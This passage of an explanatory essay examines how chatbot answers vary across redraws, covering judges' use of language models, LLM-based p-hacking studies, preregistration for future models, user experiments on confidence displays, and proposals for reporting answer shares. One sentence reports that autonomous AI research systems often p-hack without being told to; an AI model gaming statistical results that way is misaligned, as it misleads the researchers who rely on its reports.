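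In *Generative Misinterpretation*, which Nielsen and colleagues also discuss, James Grimmelmann and colleagues question whether language models meet even minimal standards of consistency and reliability in interpretation. One of their objections would apply however much the models improved. They argue that a ruling gets its authority partly from the social practices that surround judging, and that a text doesn't acquire that authority by resembling a reasoned opinion.

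Newsom had answered some of these points before the critics published. In *Snell* he conceded that models can make things up, that their training data leave out speech that never reaches the internet, and that lawyers or judges might try to manipulate them. He replied that dictionaries have faults too, since few readers know how the editors work and judges already use discretion in choosing among definitions. In *Deleon* he stood by the proposal but wanted models only in an "auxiliary role" beside dictionaries and the established rules of interpretation, and he disclaimed any "scientific certainty". The comparison with dictionaries doesn't answer the objection about wording, because a judge can't change a dictionary's definition by rephrasing the question. Newsom did agree that finding the proper question is critically important. Waldon and colleagues thank him for comments on their article.

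Some American judges require a human to review anything a language model wrote for a lawyer, or require the lawyer to disclose it. In 2025 Nielsen and colleagues looked at 20 recent filings before California judges with such requirements and found no disclosures. Either the lawyers hadn't used a model or they hadn't disclosed it. A lawyer who complies with a disclosure rule tells the court that a model helped, but not how many answers came before the one in the brief.

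### Trying prompts until the result is significant

Scientists had a version of this problem long before chatbots. By convention, they call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than 5% of the time. If there is no real effect, someone who tests the data in 20 independent ways therefore has a 64% chance of getting at least one significant result, by the same arithmetic that applies to redraws. Trying analyses until one is significant, and reporting only that one, is called *p-hacking*, after the p-value, the number used to measure significance.

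Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, discuss Brian Wansink's food laboratory at Cornell University, which had reported that larger plates make people overeat and that cartoon stickers make children eat more apples. Investigators found that the laboratory had often sliced and reanalysed its data until significant effects appeared. Eighteen papers were retracted, and Wansink resigned.

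Many social scientists now use language models to label large numbers of texts, then run statistics on the labels. A researcher who dislikes the result can reword the prompt or switch models, get new labels and test again. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) defines LLM hacking as any case in which such choices lead to a wrong conclusion, whether or not anyone intended it. Unlike ordinary p-hacking, which changes the analysis, LLM hacking changes the data that go into it, and a researcher can do both.

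To measure the risk, the researchers took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies. The tasks came with reference labels, mostly from people. One task was to judge whether sentences in British party manifestos were economically left-wing or right-wing. From these tasks the researchers built 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. Eighteen models then labelled the texts, with five to seven reasonable prompts for each task, and produced 13 million labels. The researchers ran the same test of each hypothesis on the reference labels and on each set of model labels, and counted a model's result as wrong if it led to a different conclusion from the reference labels.

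GPT-4o, the most reliable model, led to a wrong conclusion 31% of the time, and the smallest models about half the time. These averages give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real effect. Where there was no effect, GPT-4o's labels produced a false effect in 26% of cases. Where there was an effect, its labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%. These are the risks for an honest researcher who picks one reasonable prompt. The table shows how often a dishonest researcher could have found at least one combination of model and prompt that gave a particular wrong result.

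| Wrong result wanted | Choosing among all 18 models | Choosing among the seven best |
|---|---|---|
| A significant effect where there is none | 94.4% | 69.7% |
| No significant effect where there is one | 98.1% | 68.1% |
| A significant effect in the wrong direction | 68.3% | – |

Baumann and colleagues write that a handful of prompt paraphrases is enough to present almost anything as significant. This understates the search, which covered 18 models with five to seven prompts each, or 90 to 126 combinations. The seven best models give 35 to 49 combinations, and none of these produced a false effect for about three in ten of the hypotheses with no real effect. Each of the seven models produced a false effect roughly 27% of the time. If their errors had been independent, 35 tries would almost always have produced at least one. The errors must have clustered on the same hypotheses, much as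 a chatbot's repeated answers share its mistakes.

Whether a prompt was detailed or included examples accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors. No style of prompt reliably causes or prevents a false result. A dishonest researcher can still exploit unpredictable differences between prompts by looking at the results before choosing which prompt to use.

Baumann and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so their study covers rewording questions and switching models, not rerunning the same prompt. A low temperature also makes the selection harder to detect. A reader who runs the reported prompt on the reported model will probably get much the same labels, and Thomas and colleagues point out that the finding will then look reproducible. Similarly, the landlord who confirms that the tenant's screenshot is genuine still can't tell whether the tenant discarded other answers.

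The models in the study are old, and better ones should make fewer labelling errors, but greater accuracy would only partly prevent wrong conclusions. On one task, some labels scored 93% on a standard measure of accuracy but led to wrong conclusions half the time. A few errors can create a false difference between two groups if most of them occur in one group. The reference labels also contain errors, although the researchers excluded texts on which the human labellers disagreed.

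### Registering a test for a model that doesn't exist yet

The usual defence against p-hacking is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypothesis and analysis plan before they collect the data. This works because they can't try out analyses on data that don't yet exist. With a language model, however, a researcher can try fifty prompts and then preregister the one that gave the preferred result.

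In June 2026, Thomas and colleagues proposed a way to close this loophole. The researcher tries out prompts on current models, then registers the final prompt, the settings, the statistical test and a rule for which future models qualify. The researcher then runs the analysis that counts on the first qualifying model released after registration. The rule must let an outsider tell whether a new model qualifies, so it might list certain model families, a maximum price and a minimum benchmark score. It should also cover what happens if the new model gives too many unusable answers. The method works only if prompts that happen to push today's model towards a false result often fail to do the same to the next one.

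They tested this with 20 models from four companies and 11 combinations of prompt and settings, using two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether a human or an AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020. The researchers assumed that humans had written them all, because chatbots weren't widely available yet. In the other, models read food diaries for 100 pairs of consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. Nothing had happened between the two days, so the later day should have had fewer about half the time.

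| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| True figure | 0% AI | Later day lower in 50% |
| Counted as a false result | 3% or more | 53% or more |
| False results | 23 | 44 |
| Of these, not repeated on the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |
| All usable results below the threshold | 88% | 76% |

With the food diaries, 76% of all results stayed below the threshold (last row). Configurations that had just produced a false result stayed below it on the next model at nearly the same rate, 73%, so most of those false results were probably luck. A model guessing at random would name the later day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time. An ordinary 5% test would set the threshold at 59%, which only two of the 44 reached. With the peer reviews, false results did carry over. A false result was followed by another 26% of the time, while only 12% of all results were false. The method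 seems better at removing false results caused by luck than those caused by a real slant in the prompt.

Thomas and colleagues applied the method to their own study, which they registered on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven configurations had given a false result on the previous model, GPT 5.4, but six of them did not give one on Grok 4.20. The method also seems to preserve real findings. When the researchers changed the mix of food diaries so that the later day really was lower more often, testing on the next model confirmed the effect about as often as a second test on the same model did.

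They considered how a researcher might cheat despite registering a configuration. Registering the one with the most extreme result, or the one that had worked on the most earlier models, still failed at least 60% of the time. Staying with one company's models brought the failure rate as low as 50% in some cases, though the samples were small. A researcher could also register many versions in private and reveal only the one that worked. Some registries make this harder by blocking near-duplicates or publishing every registration after a delay. Four of the six models released after the registration still gave a false result under at least one configuration, so waiting for a better model isn't enough.

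Two yes-or-no tasks with 100 items each are a narrow test, and a prompt that slants every model in the same direction would pass. The wait is short, a median of about ten days between releases. Thomas and colleagues also want AI systems that do research on their own to follow the method, because other researchers have found that such systems often p-hack without anyone telling them to.

### Safeguards a court or a laboratory could use

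Newsom's appendix and the recommendations of Baumann and colleagues both start from the rule that every run should be reported. The rule depends on honesty, because a judge or researcher can always make a few private attempts first. Courts have the advantage of an opponent with a reason to check. If a lawyer cites a chatbot, the other side can ask for the full history or run the question itself, although it may then choose its own favourite answer.

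Settling a question's wording in advance deals with slanted phrasing, which repeated runs can't reveal. Researchers can register their prompts. In a lawsuit, the two sides could agree on a wording before anyone tries it, or each could draft one and the court could run both. Waldon and colleagues' checklist also calls for several models and several prompts, along with a record of the settings.

Fixing the number of runs in advance adds less if the reader sees every answer. It mainly lets the reader check that no answers are missing, because if a judge orders 30 runs and the appendix contains only 26, the difference would need explaining. Fixing the number also stops a judge from adding runs until the answers seem to share a common core.

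All three rules require some trust, but nobody can secretly rehearse a question on a model that doesn't exist yet, so a court could register its question in advance for the next model released. Courts could tolerate the wait, since almost three years passed between Deleon's resentencing hearing and the ruling on his appeal. But a judge who had done this with the trampoline question might have got a firm yes or a firm no, depending on which company released a model first. A court would therefore have to name several models and report all their answers.

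Researchers can also check a model against people. Baumann and colleagues found false effects in about 10% of cases when they used just 100 human labels and no model, compared with 30% to 40% when they added model labels without correcting for the errors in those labels. The nearest equivalent for the ordinary meaning of a word is a survey. Newsom called a survey of every American speaker ideal but unrealistic. A survey of a few hundred people would be realistic, and unlike thirty answers from three chatbots, it would sample how people use the word.

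## Experiments that show users several answers or a stated confidence

Judge Newsom printed thirty answers and let readers weigh them, but an ordinary chat page shows one answer at a time. Researchers have tested how people respond when they see several answers, or when they see a model's *stated confidence*, which is its own estimate, in words or numbers, of how likely its answer is to be right. Most of this work is about deference to the model. The researchers usually chose the answers people saw, so few participants asked again, and none had to pick an answer to show somebody else.

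### One, two or three passages

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Each person gave an answer, read one, two or three AI-written passages, and then answered three questions about them. The right answer was the United Kingdom, but some passages named Germany. ChatGPT 3.5 had given both answers to the same question. The researchers edited its replies so that passages naming the same country differed only in wording.

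People who read conflicting passages rated the AI as less capable, by about 0.16 standard deviations. Unadjusted scores on the questions were similar, but theirs were about 0.13 standard deviations higher after the researchers adjusted for how many passages were right and which one came first. The test was called a measure of comprehension, but it partly measured whether readers ended up with the true answer.

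Two conflicting passages improved scores, while three had no clear effect. Lee and colleagues suggest that most readers of three passages seem to have taken the majority answer and ignored a right answer in the minority. They add that people may have skimmed, since each passage ran up to 180 words. When the researchers resampled their data to imitate models of different accuracy, readers of three passages scored lower than readers of one at nearly every level. Following the majority should have helped when the model was usually right, so the extra reading probably lowered scores too.

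Lee and colleagues also counted how many people gave up their own first answer for the one that most of the passages gave.

| What people read | Switched to the passages' answer |
|---|---|
| One passage | 14 of 15 |
| Two that agreed | 21 of 21 |
| Three that agreed | 19 of 21 |
| Three that split two to one | 38 of 54 |

When all three passages agreed, 95% of these people switched answers, compared with 70% when one passage disagreed. The dissenting passage helped some people keep a right answer and others keep a wrong one. When all three passages were wrong, 18 of 19 people who had been right abandoned their answer, compared with 11 of 16 when only two were wrong. When all three were right, 36 of 38 people who had been wrong corrected themselves, compared with 27 of 38 when one was wrong.

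Some participants sided with what they already thought. One chose the passage that matched their prior knowledge. Another, who had read two conflicting passages, reasoned that their earlier answer might be correct because one of the passages agreed with it. By the arithmetic in the landlord example, a yes and a no from the same chatbot cancel out, so this participant had no new reason to believe the answer. Others chose the passage that seemed more fluent or more logical. One participant was confident because Germany "came out twice", although the two passages were paraphrases of the same mistake.

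Lee and colleagues recommend showing two answers unless the model is right more than about 90% of the time, in which case one is enough. Their results don't clearly support that cut-off, because the benefit of a second passage grew as accuracy rose. They also used only one question, and few people had a stake in the answer. Someone who does have a stake, such as a woman who wants her sister to be in the wrong, may find it easier to dismiss the passage she dislikes.

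### Ten answers at once

In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people one answer from GPT-4, ten answers, and another ten with the similarities highlighted in colour. Each person worked on a single question, such as who invented the light bulb or how an engineer should balance work and life. They rated the AI on trust and on how human it seemed. The number of answers had no significant effect on either rating.

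The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real effect. Opposite effects may also have cancelled out, because the ten answers agreed on some questions and conflicted on others. In the interviews, participants said agreement raised their trust and conflict lowered it. One participant, who saw GPT-4 contradict itself on a logic puzzle, concluded that "it has no idea what it's talking about" and said a single answer would have been easier to believe.

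Agreement among the answers also made some people less careful. When asked whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, GPT-4 gave the same main answer every time, which in this case was correct. One participant said that in such a case "I wouldn't even check Google." Another took the repetition to mean that the model was drawing on a reliable source or database.

A careful reader of the ten answers to the logic puzzle could still go wrong. Clarissa is the youngest in her family and has a brother, so she must have an elder brother. Keira is the oldest in hers, so she can't have one. Of the ten answers printed in the paper, eight begin by naming Keira, but two of those eight then contradict their opening line by saying that Clarissa has an elder brother. Someone who counted the opening lines would have chosen Keira, but someone who followed the reasoning had a good chance of finding the mistake.

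Some participants saw variation in the model's answers as a strength. One thought differing answers about the light bulb showed how much the model knew. Another, who had asked for advice, trusted ten answers more than a single answer because "I can always find some information that I really approve of."

That last remark describes choosing from a list. If a chatbot gives the yes the woman wants a quarter of the time, a page of ten answers will include at least one yes 94% of the time. She wouldn't need to press a button or open new conversations, and she could truthfully say she had asked only once. Google's Bard gave users a smaller version of this choice, since it could return three answers together.

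The same page would also show her seven or eight noes, which might change her mind or at least make it harder to believe that the AI agrees with her. In the dice experiments, though, people seem to have felt more comfortable reporting the number they wanted after seeing it on a later roll. Showing every answer probably reduces honest mistakes and makes deliberate selection easier. Her relatives benefit only if they see the noes too, and she can crop the page to the one answer she likes.

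### Contradictions, explanations and sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) begins with a study of 16 people who answered factual and mathematical questions using ChatGPT-4o, sending as many messages as they liked. They then did the same tasks again with suggested follow-ups, such as asking for sources or telling the chatbot it was wrong. This is closer to asking again until the answer suits than the studies with ready-made passages are, although nobody had a preferred answer and challenging an answer isn't the same as asking the original question again.

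On 44 of the 47 repeated tasks, people ended with the same answer as before. Their confidence rose on 19 tasks and fell on eight. Some people said they felt surer because ChatGPT had repeated its answer, and some said they felt less sure because it had changed its answer. Going back to the chatbot therefore raised people's confidence more often than it corrected their answers. It did sometimes help, as when one participant noticed that ChatGPT had given two different years for Tesla's first car, questioned it three more times and reached the right answer.

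In the main experiment, 308 participants each answered eight yes-or-no or two-choice questions with help from an invented assistant called Theta. Theta was right half the time, but the researchers didn't tell participants this. Some of its answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
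|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people guess wrong, which is why participants agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones when the answers came without explanations or sources. Explanations made participants agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources were a useful signal, making participants agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones.

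Yet 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. This may be because more careful people are more likely to click. Someone who sees only a screenshot of the answer can't click its links, so they have to search for the source to get the same benefit.

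Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. This suggests that people who notice a contradiction can use it to judge the answer. But only three explanations had one, and the researchers hadn't assigned contradictions at random, so those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

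These contradictions were inside a single answer, where every reader could find them. When two separate answers contradict each other, each may read well alone, so someone who keeps only one removes the clue that made Kim and colleagues' participants more sceptical.

### What people think a chatbot knows

A single answer could provide some of the missing information if it came with a good estimate of its chance of being right. That requires *calibration*, which means that stated confidence matches accuracy. For example, answers given with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time.

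In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues compared models' internal confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who read those answers. For multiple-choice questions, they measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen option. For short trivia answers, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". The 301 participants saw the answers, usually with an explanation, but not these probabilities. They then estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

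People overestimated how often the models were right and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. People's confidence was higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence carried information about their reliability that their ordinary answers didn't convey.

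The researchers then told the models to say they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, whatever their internal confidence, and to write at different lengths. People believed the confident answers most. They also believed longer answers more, although length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A user could therefore get a more persuasive screenshot, without any better evidence, by asking a chatbot for a long, confident answer.

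Steyvers and colleagues examined the effect of honest wording by keeping only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers didn't improve. Most participants didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they overruled the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

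A relative in the family chat may only need to learn that the answer is doubtful and give it less weight, without finding a better one. The experiments used GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o. These models are all old now, and newer ones may express doubt differently by default.

Even an honest display is only as informative as the model's confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), which reviews earlier measurements, puts the same ranking score at 70% to 85% for realistic factual questions. One method it covers, semantic entropy, samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how spread out they are. This is close to measuring answer shares, and it averaged 79% across 30 combinations of model and task. In about one in five pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the wrong one would look at least as steady as the right one. In an example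 from the review, a model that withheld doubtful answers to reduce its error rate from 25% to 5% would also have to withhold more than half of its right answers.

### Percentages, labels and warnings

The largest test of confidence displays, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), showed each of 5,151 American chatbot users one example of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer was either right or wrong, and it came with a label of high or low confidence, a confidence figure of 85% or 30%, source icons, source icons with a sentence about how well the sources agreed, or nothing. Participants hadn't asked the question themselves, so they were in much the same position as a third-party reader, except that no one was trying to persuade them.

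The indicators had a small effect on how people saw the chatbot, but it disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. In interviews beforehand, some people said they would be more forgiving of a wrong answer if the chatbot had marked it as doubtful. The experiment gives little evidence that such warnings build lasting trust in a chatbot.

The interviews suggest that the effects were small partly because people did not agree on what a confidence percentage means. Some took it as the chance that the answer is right, others as the share of the answer that is accurate, and others as how closely the answer follows its source. Several switched between meanings within one interview. One thought that high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so users didn't need to.

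A count of draws has a more definite meaning, but people could easily misread "eight of ten answers were yes" as an 80% chance that yes is right. In the landlord's example, with its fixed lean, even ten yeses out of ten would support a chance of only about 87.5%.

Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 chatbot users. The least common ways users checked an answer were asking the AI how confident it was and comparing several chatbots. About half (52%) said one reason they check is to be accurate before passing information on. This suggests that many people care about the accuracy of what they pass on, though it doesn't show how often they check or whether they stop when they find agreement. Users most wanted low-confidence warnings for health advice, where 79% rated them important, compared with 58% for relationship and family advice.

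Other experiments found that people can say they trust an AI less without acting differently. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), warnings about the risks of using chatbots for health information lowered people's trust in chatbots, but they remained just as confident in their own decisions about when to use one. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool that sets the claims in an AI's answer beside evidence from scholarly papers. Its 26 participants trusted the AI less when they had the tool, but did not rely on the AI significantly less. With a sample that small, a modest change in behaviour could have gone undetected.

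Some displays of uncertainty worked against their purpose. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty marks on individual words, marks on the relations an answer asserts, and one rating for the whole answer. Marks on words made people agree with the AI more often. Marks on relations made people click fewer links and do fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the marks instead. The single rating lowered people's confidence in their final answers. Developers who add a sign of doubt to a product therefore need to test whether it makes people check more or less.

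### Viewing the whole range of answers

Researchers who write prompts for their work have a practical reason to look at many answers. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which some people developing prompts stopped as soon as the behaviour they wanted appeared once. They were probably fooling themselves rather than an audience. Reif and colleagues interviewed 13 researchers, one of whom had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times.

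The GROVE tool draws many answers as paths through one diagram. The paths merge where answers share words and split where they differ. When a model was repeatedly asked to name a Greek god or goddess, it kept naming Zeus in slightly different sentences, which the diagram makes obvious.

In three online studies, people compared the diagram with a plain list of the same answers.

| Task | Participants | More accurate display |
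|---|---|---|
| Judge which of two sets of answers varies more | 47 | Diagram, by 12 points |
| Answer questions about one set of 20 answers | 44 | List, by 6 points |
| Find specific differences between two sets of 20 | 40 | List, by 10 points |

The accuracy figures leave out people who ran out of time on one of the displays, including 18 of the 44 participants in the second study. The answers described monsters and places for a fantasy game, so the studies don't show how people would read a range of verdicts on a quarrel. For a yes-or-no question, two numbers would show the split more simply than a diagram. The original answers would still matter, because a reader may want to know the reasons given for yes even when most answers were no.

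Counting answers is harder with open questions. One researcher asked for stories about a boy and his pet and got many different plots, all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. Whether those stories count as one answer or many depends on what the reader wants to know.

### A running tally beside the answer

A chatbot could keep a tally of its answers whenever someone regenerates one. It might note beside the woman's fourth answer that three of the four said no. Lee and colleagues suggest a similar score, giving the percentage of outputs that share an answer, along with passages for the two most common answers, but their experiment didn't test this. Their result for three passages gives some reason to expect a tally to work better than full texts, since people were already counting and a tally would save them the reading.

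A tally would still have to reach the person the woman shows the answer to. If it sits beside the answer, she can crop it out. If the chatbot writes it into the answer's first sentence, she would have to edit the text to remove it. She also started a new conversation each time, so the chatbot would have to recognise the same question across conversations, and it would have no record of what she had asked on another account or service.

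Stopping when she gets the answer she wants also distorts the percentage. Suppose many users want a yes, the chatbot says yes a quarter of the time, and each user stops at the first yes. A quarter of them stop after one answer, with a tally of 100% yes. Across all users, the tallies average 46% yes, nearly twice the true share. To avoid this, the chatbot could generate a fixed number of fresh answers in the background and report those shares, whatever the user does. A statement of the answer shares is called a *variation report*.

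### Shared links that carry every draw

Instead of a screenshot, the woman could send her relatives a link to the conversation. If the link included every regenerated answer, which ChatGPT already stores with the conversation, they would see the three noes along with the yes. Such a link would also help honest people. A tenant who asked only once could prove it, and the landlord wouldn't have to trust the answer less in case there had been other tries.

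How the page presents the other answers would probably matter. Most of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened a source, so many relatives might never see the "no" answers if they had to click a button to reveal them. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, people were less likely to get the main answer right when a wrong passage came first. Putting the selected answer at the top could give it a similar advantage. The sender would have less control if the page opened with the count or the most common answer.

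The woman got her four answers in four separate conversations, so a link to the whole of the last one would still show only the yes. Her relatives might trust it more than a screenshot, because she would appear to have asked only once. To prevent that, the page would need a notice that it covers only one conversation.

### One stored answer for repeated questions

A service could also remove the variation by saving an answer and giving it to everyone who asks the same question. *Worth the Wait?* shows how people reacted when compar:IA, a website run by the French Ministry of Culture, did something similar to save money. Visitors to the site put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. From March 2026, the site stored models' answers to opening questions. When a question came up again within 48 hours, the site randomly showed either a stored answer or a newly generated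 one.

Visitors strongly preferred new answers to stored ones. Of the 474 votes that picked a winner between a stored and a new answer, 22% went to the stored one. The researchers also found 265 texts that had received such votes both as new answers and as stored ones. These texts won 57% of their votes when new and 29% when stored. Voters also called the same texts superficial or incorrect more often when they were stored.

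The likely reason is how the answers appeared. New answers unfolded on the screen over a median of 4.3 seconds, while stored ones appeared in about 0.3 seconds. The site's designers had meant to replay stored answers gradually, but a software fault cut the pauses short. Visitors weren't told which answers were stored, so they can't have been objecting to storage itself. It is unclear whether the penalty would disappear if stored answers were replayed at a readable pace, which the researchers suggest testing.

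The votes also don't show how people would react to getting the same answer after asking again. On compar:IA, the repeated questions came largely from different visitors, such as students asking for the capital of France. Someone who presses a regenerate button because they dislike an answer is asking for a different one. If the same words come back immediately, they may think the button is broken, or reword the question.

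A user could get around this kind of storage by rewording the question. compar:IA matched questions by their exact text, ignoring only capital letters and surrounding spaces, so a user who added a word would get a newly generated answer. The site also stored up to five answers to each question and picked one at random, so even an identical question could return a different answer.

If a service stored only the first answer the model gave to each question, there would be a one-in-four chance that it stored a yes to the question about the sister, and everyone who asked in those words would then get that yes. Storing the majority answer from several draws would avoid this, but it would also hide the fact that the model's answer is sometimes yes. A user might reasonably want to know that when people disagree about the question.

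## Whether a chatbot should tell users how much its answers vary

A service that generates several answers before it replies could tell the user how often each one came up, instead of showing only the most common one. Developers have already published rules for the closely related problem of what a model should say when it is unsure.

### What developers tell their models to do

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The 27 October 2025 version tells models to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should influence what the user does (OpenAI, 2025). The more harm a wrong answer could cause, the more explicit the model should be about its uncertainty. It should use ordinary phrases such as "I think" or "I'm not sure", and avoid percentages unless the user or developer asks for them.

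OpenAI listed five sources of uncertainty: gaps in knowledge or reasoning, outdated information, unclear requests, matters nobody can settle, and predictions. The list omits variation between answers to the same prompt. The closest rule, on sycophancy, requires the facts in an answer to stay the same however the user phrases the question. A model could follow that rule and still give different answers when a user repeats the same wording.

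The 2025 Spec also ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. When a model should hedge also depends on how much better each outcome is than the next. Suppose the outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and the model has a 70% chance of being right. A confident answer then averages 2.8 points and a hedged one 2.4, so the model should answer confidently. If a confident wrong answer scores -4, as it might when the question is about a drug dose, a confident answer averages only 1.6 points and hedging is better. With those values, hedging is best whenever the chance of being right is between 50% and 83%.

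OpenAI has since revised the Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version, which is organised around five values, on 29 October 2026. One value is honesty and transparency, which includes the model being truthful about its uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI also removed much of its detailed style guidance, so a rule as specific as the one on percentages may have changed. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

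OpenAI's published test of whether its models follow the Spec would not detect variation in a model's answers to the same prompt. Guo and Wolfe (2026) write in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* that the company gives a model 596 short conversations and takes one response to each. An AI grader scores each response five times, and the company uses the median, which allows for variation in the grader's scores. GPT-5.4 Thinking complied 87% of the time, but a second set of responses might have failed on different prompts.

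Anthropic uses its counterpart to the Spec, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in training. It sets out the company's intentions for its model's values and behaviour. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* lists "calibrated" among the honesty traits that Anthropic wants in its model. An online summary, also titled *Claude's Constitution*, adds that the model should not show "epistemic cowardice", which means being vague to avoid taking a position. It also quotes Anthropic's view that excessive caution is as real a risk as harm.

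Calibration would give users some of the same warning as a report of how much answers vary. A calibrated model that happens to give its less common answer to a factual question should give it with low confidence, so the tenant would see that the lucky yes was doubtful. But calibration concerns how often answers are correct, so it offers no obvious way to tell the woman that the verdict on her sister would probably change if she asked again.

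Other developers are still drafting their rules. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* went out for public consultation in September 2026.

### The argument for telling users

The case for a variation report rests on four claims:

1. A single confident answer suggests that the model would give the same answer again.
2. For some questions, it would not.
3. The user can't see the other answers.
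4. A third-party reader can allow for selection only if the selected answer carries some sign of it.

A plain yes to the tenant's question is a statement about the law, so it isn't false merely because the chatbot might say no next time. But people are used to sources that stay the same each time they look, such as printed dictionaries. Failing to mention the variation matters when knowing about it would change what the user does, which is the test OpenAI applied to uncertainty in general. A tenant who knew that four in ten answers were no would have good reason to look up the law before writing to the landlord.

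Many questions don't split at all, so a report would often just confirm the answer.

Users can check for variation by asking again, but a few tries are a poor guide. If a chatbot answers yes a quarter of the time and no otherwise, three answers will all agree 44% of the time. The model can't count its other answers either, because it has no record of what it wrote to other people. To tell users how much the answers vary, the service has to generate extra answers and count them, or developers have to train the model to estimate how often it gives each answer.

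Third-party readers have the most to gain from this disclosure. Take the chatbot with a fixed lean, which leans the right way on seven questions in eight. Suppose the tenant's yes comes with a note that two of ten fresh answers were yes. The landlord can infer that the model leans towards no, and should lower a 50% belief that the correct answer is yes to 12.5%. If eight of the ten were yes, the belief should rise to 87.5%.

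In both cases, the number of times the tenant asked hardly matters any more. It mattered because it was a clue to how the chatbot's answers split between yes and no, and the landlord now has that split. This also protects an honest tenant, because the landlord can see that the yes was typical and not lucky. The landlord still needs to see the question, since a leading question could by itself produce eight yeses in ten.

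### Cropped, skipped or misread

The tenant can crop the note out, but can't then claim to have left it out by accident. If every answer has a note, a screenshot without one looks suspicious to the landlord, so cropping gains the tenant little. Economists call this effect unravelling. But if the service adds a note only when its answers disagree, the landlord can't tell a cropped screenshot from one of a consistent answer.

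Users dislike caveats, so putting a note on every answer has a drawback. In March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to cut "unnecessary dead ends, caveats" and overly declarative phrasing, and it attributed the change to user feedback in its *Model Release Notes*. People also learn to skip a warning that never changes. They lose little by skipping it, because a caveat that appears as often on right answers as on wrong ones doesn't help them tell which is which.

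Unlike a stock caveat, a count of how many repeated attempts gave the same answer changes from question to question. A chatbot could show a small "10 of 10" beside most answers and "6 of 10" beside a few. Readers would need only a moment to read the count, and they could notice when it was missing. They might still mistake it for the chance that the answer is right, or stop looking at it after a month of seeing only "10 of 10".

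Answers can also vary because the question is ambiguous. The 2025 Spec gives the example of a user who asks for popular colleges in Rochester, which could mean the city in New York or the one in Minnesota. If seven of ten answers covered New York and three covered Minnesota, a note that the answers disagreed would mislead the user, because the user knows which city they mean and the model's list for that city might never change. The service should therefore group the answers by what they assume before it counts them. If different assumptions explain the split, the model can state its assumption or ask the user which is right. The tenant's question may also be ambiguous, since notice periods can depend on the place and the type of tenancy.

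Repeating a question in the same words can understate how much the chatbot's answers vary, since ten answers may agree while a paraphrase gets a different one. A service could instead sample answers to several neutral versions of the question, which would also weaken the effect of leading wording.

Telling users how much the answers vary might even encourage them to ask again. Once the woman reads that one answer in four is yes, she knows she can get a yes in about four tries. But a user who reads that none of ten answers agreed with them has a reason to stop. Any yes the woman got would also come with the same count, so the extra tries would gain her nothing unless she cropped the count out. A developer would have to measure which effect is larger. The service could reduce the temptation by giving the count without showing the minority answer, though some users would want to read the reasons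 for that answer.

Finally, extra answers cost money. OpenAI charges developers $5 per million output tokens for its GPT-6.1 Terra model, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. At that price, a 400-token answer costs a fifth of a cent, and ten more cost two cents. That is trivial for a tenant in a legal dispute, but a service that answered a billion questions a day would spend $20 million a day on the extra answers, and more if the model reasoned at length.

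Time is less of an obstacle, because the service can generate the ten answers simultaneously. It could save money by checking only questions where a mistake would matter, or by storing the shares for common questions. Asking the model for verdicts without reasoning would be cheaper still, but may change how often it gives each verdict.

### Making the answers steadier instead

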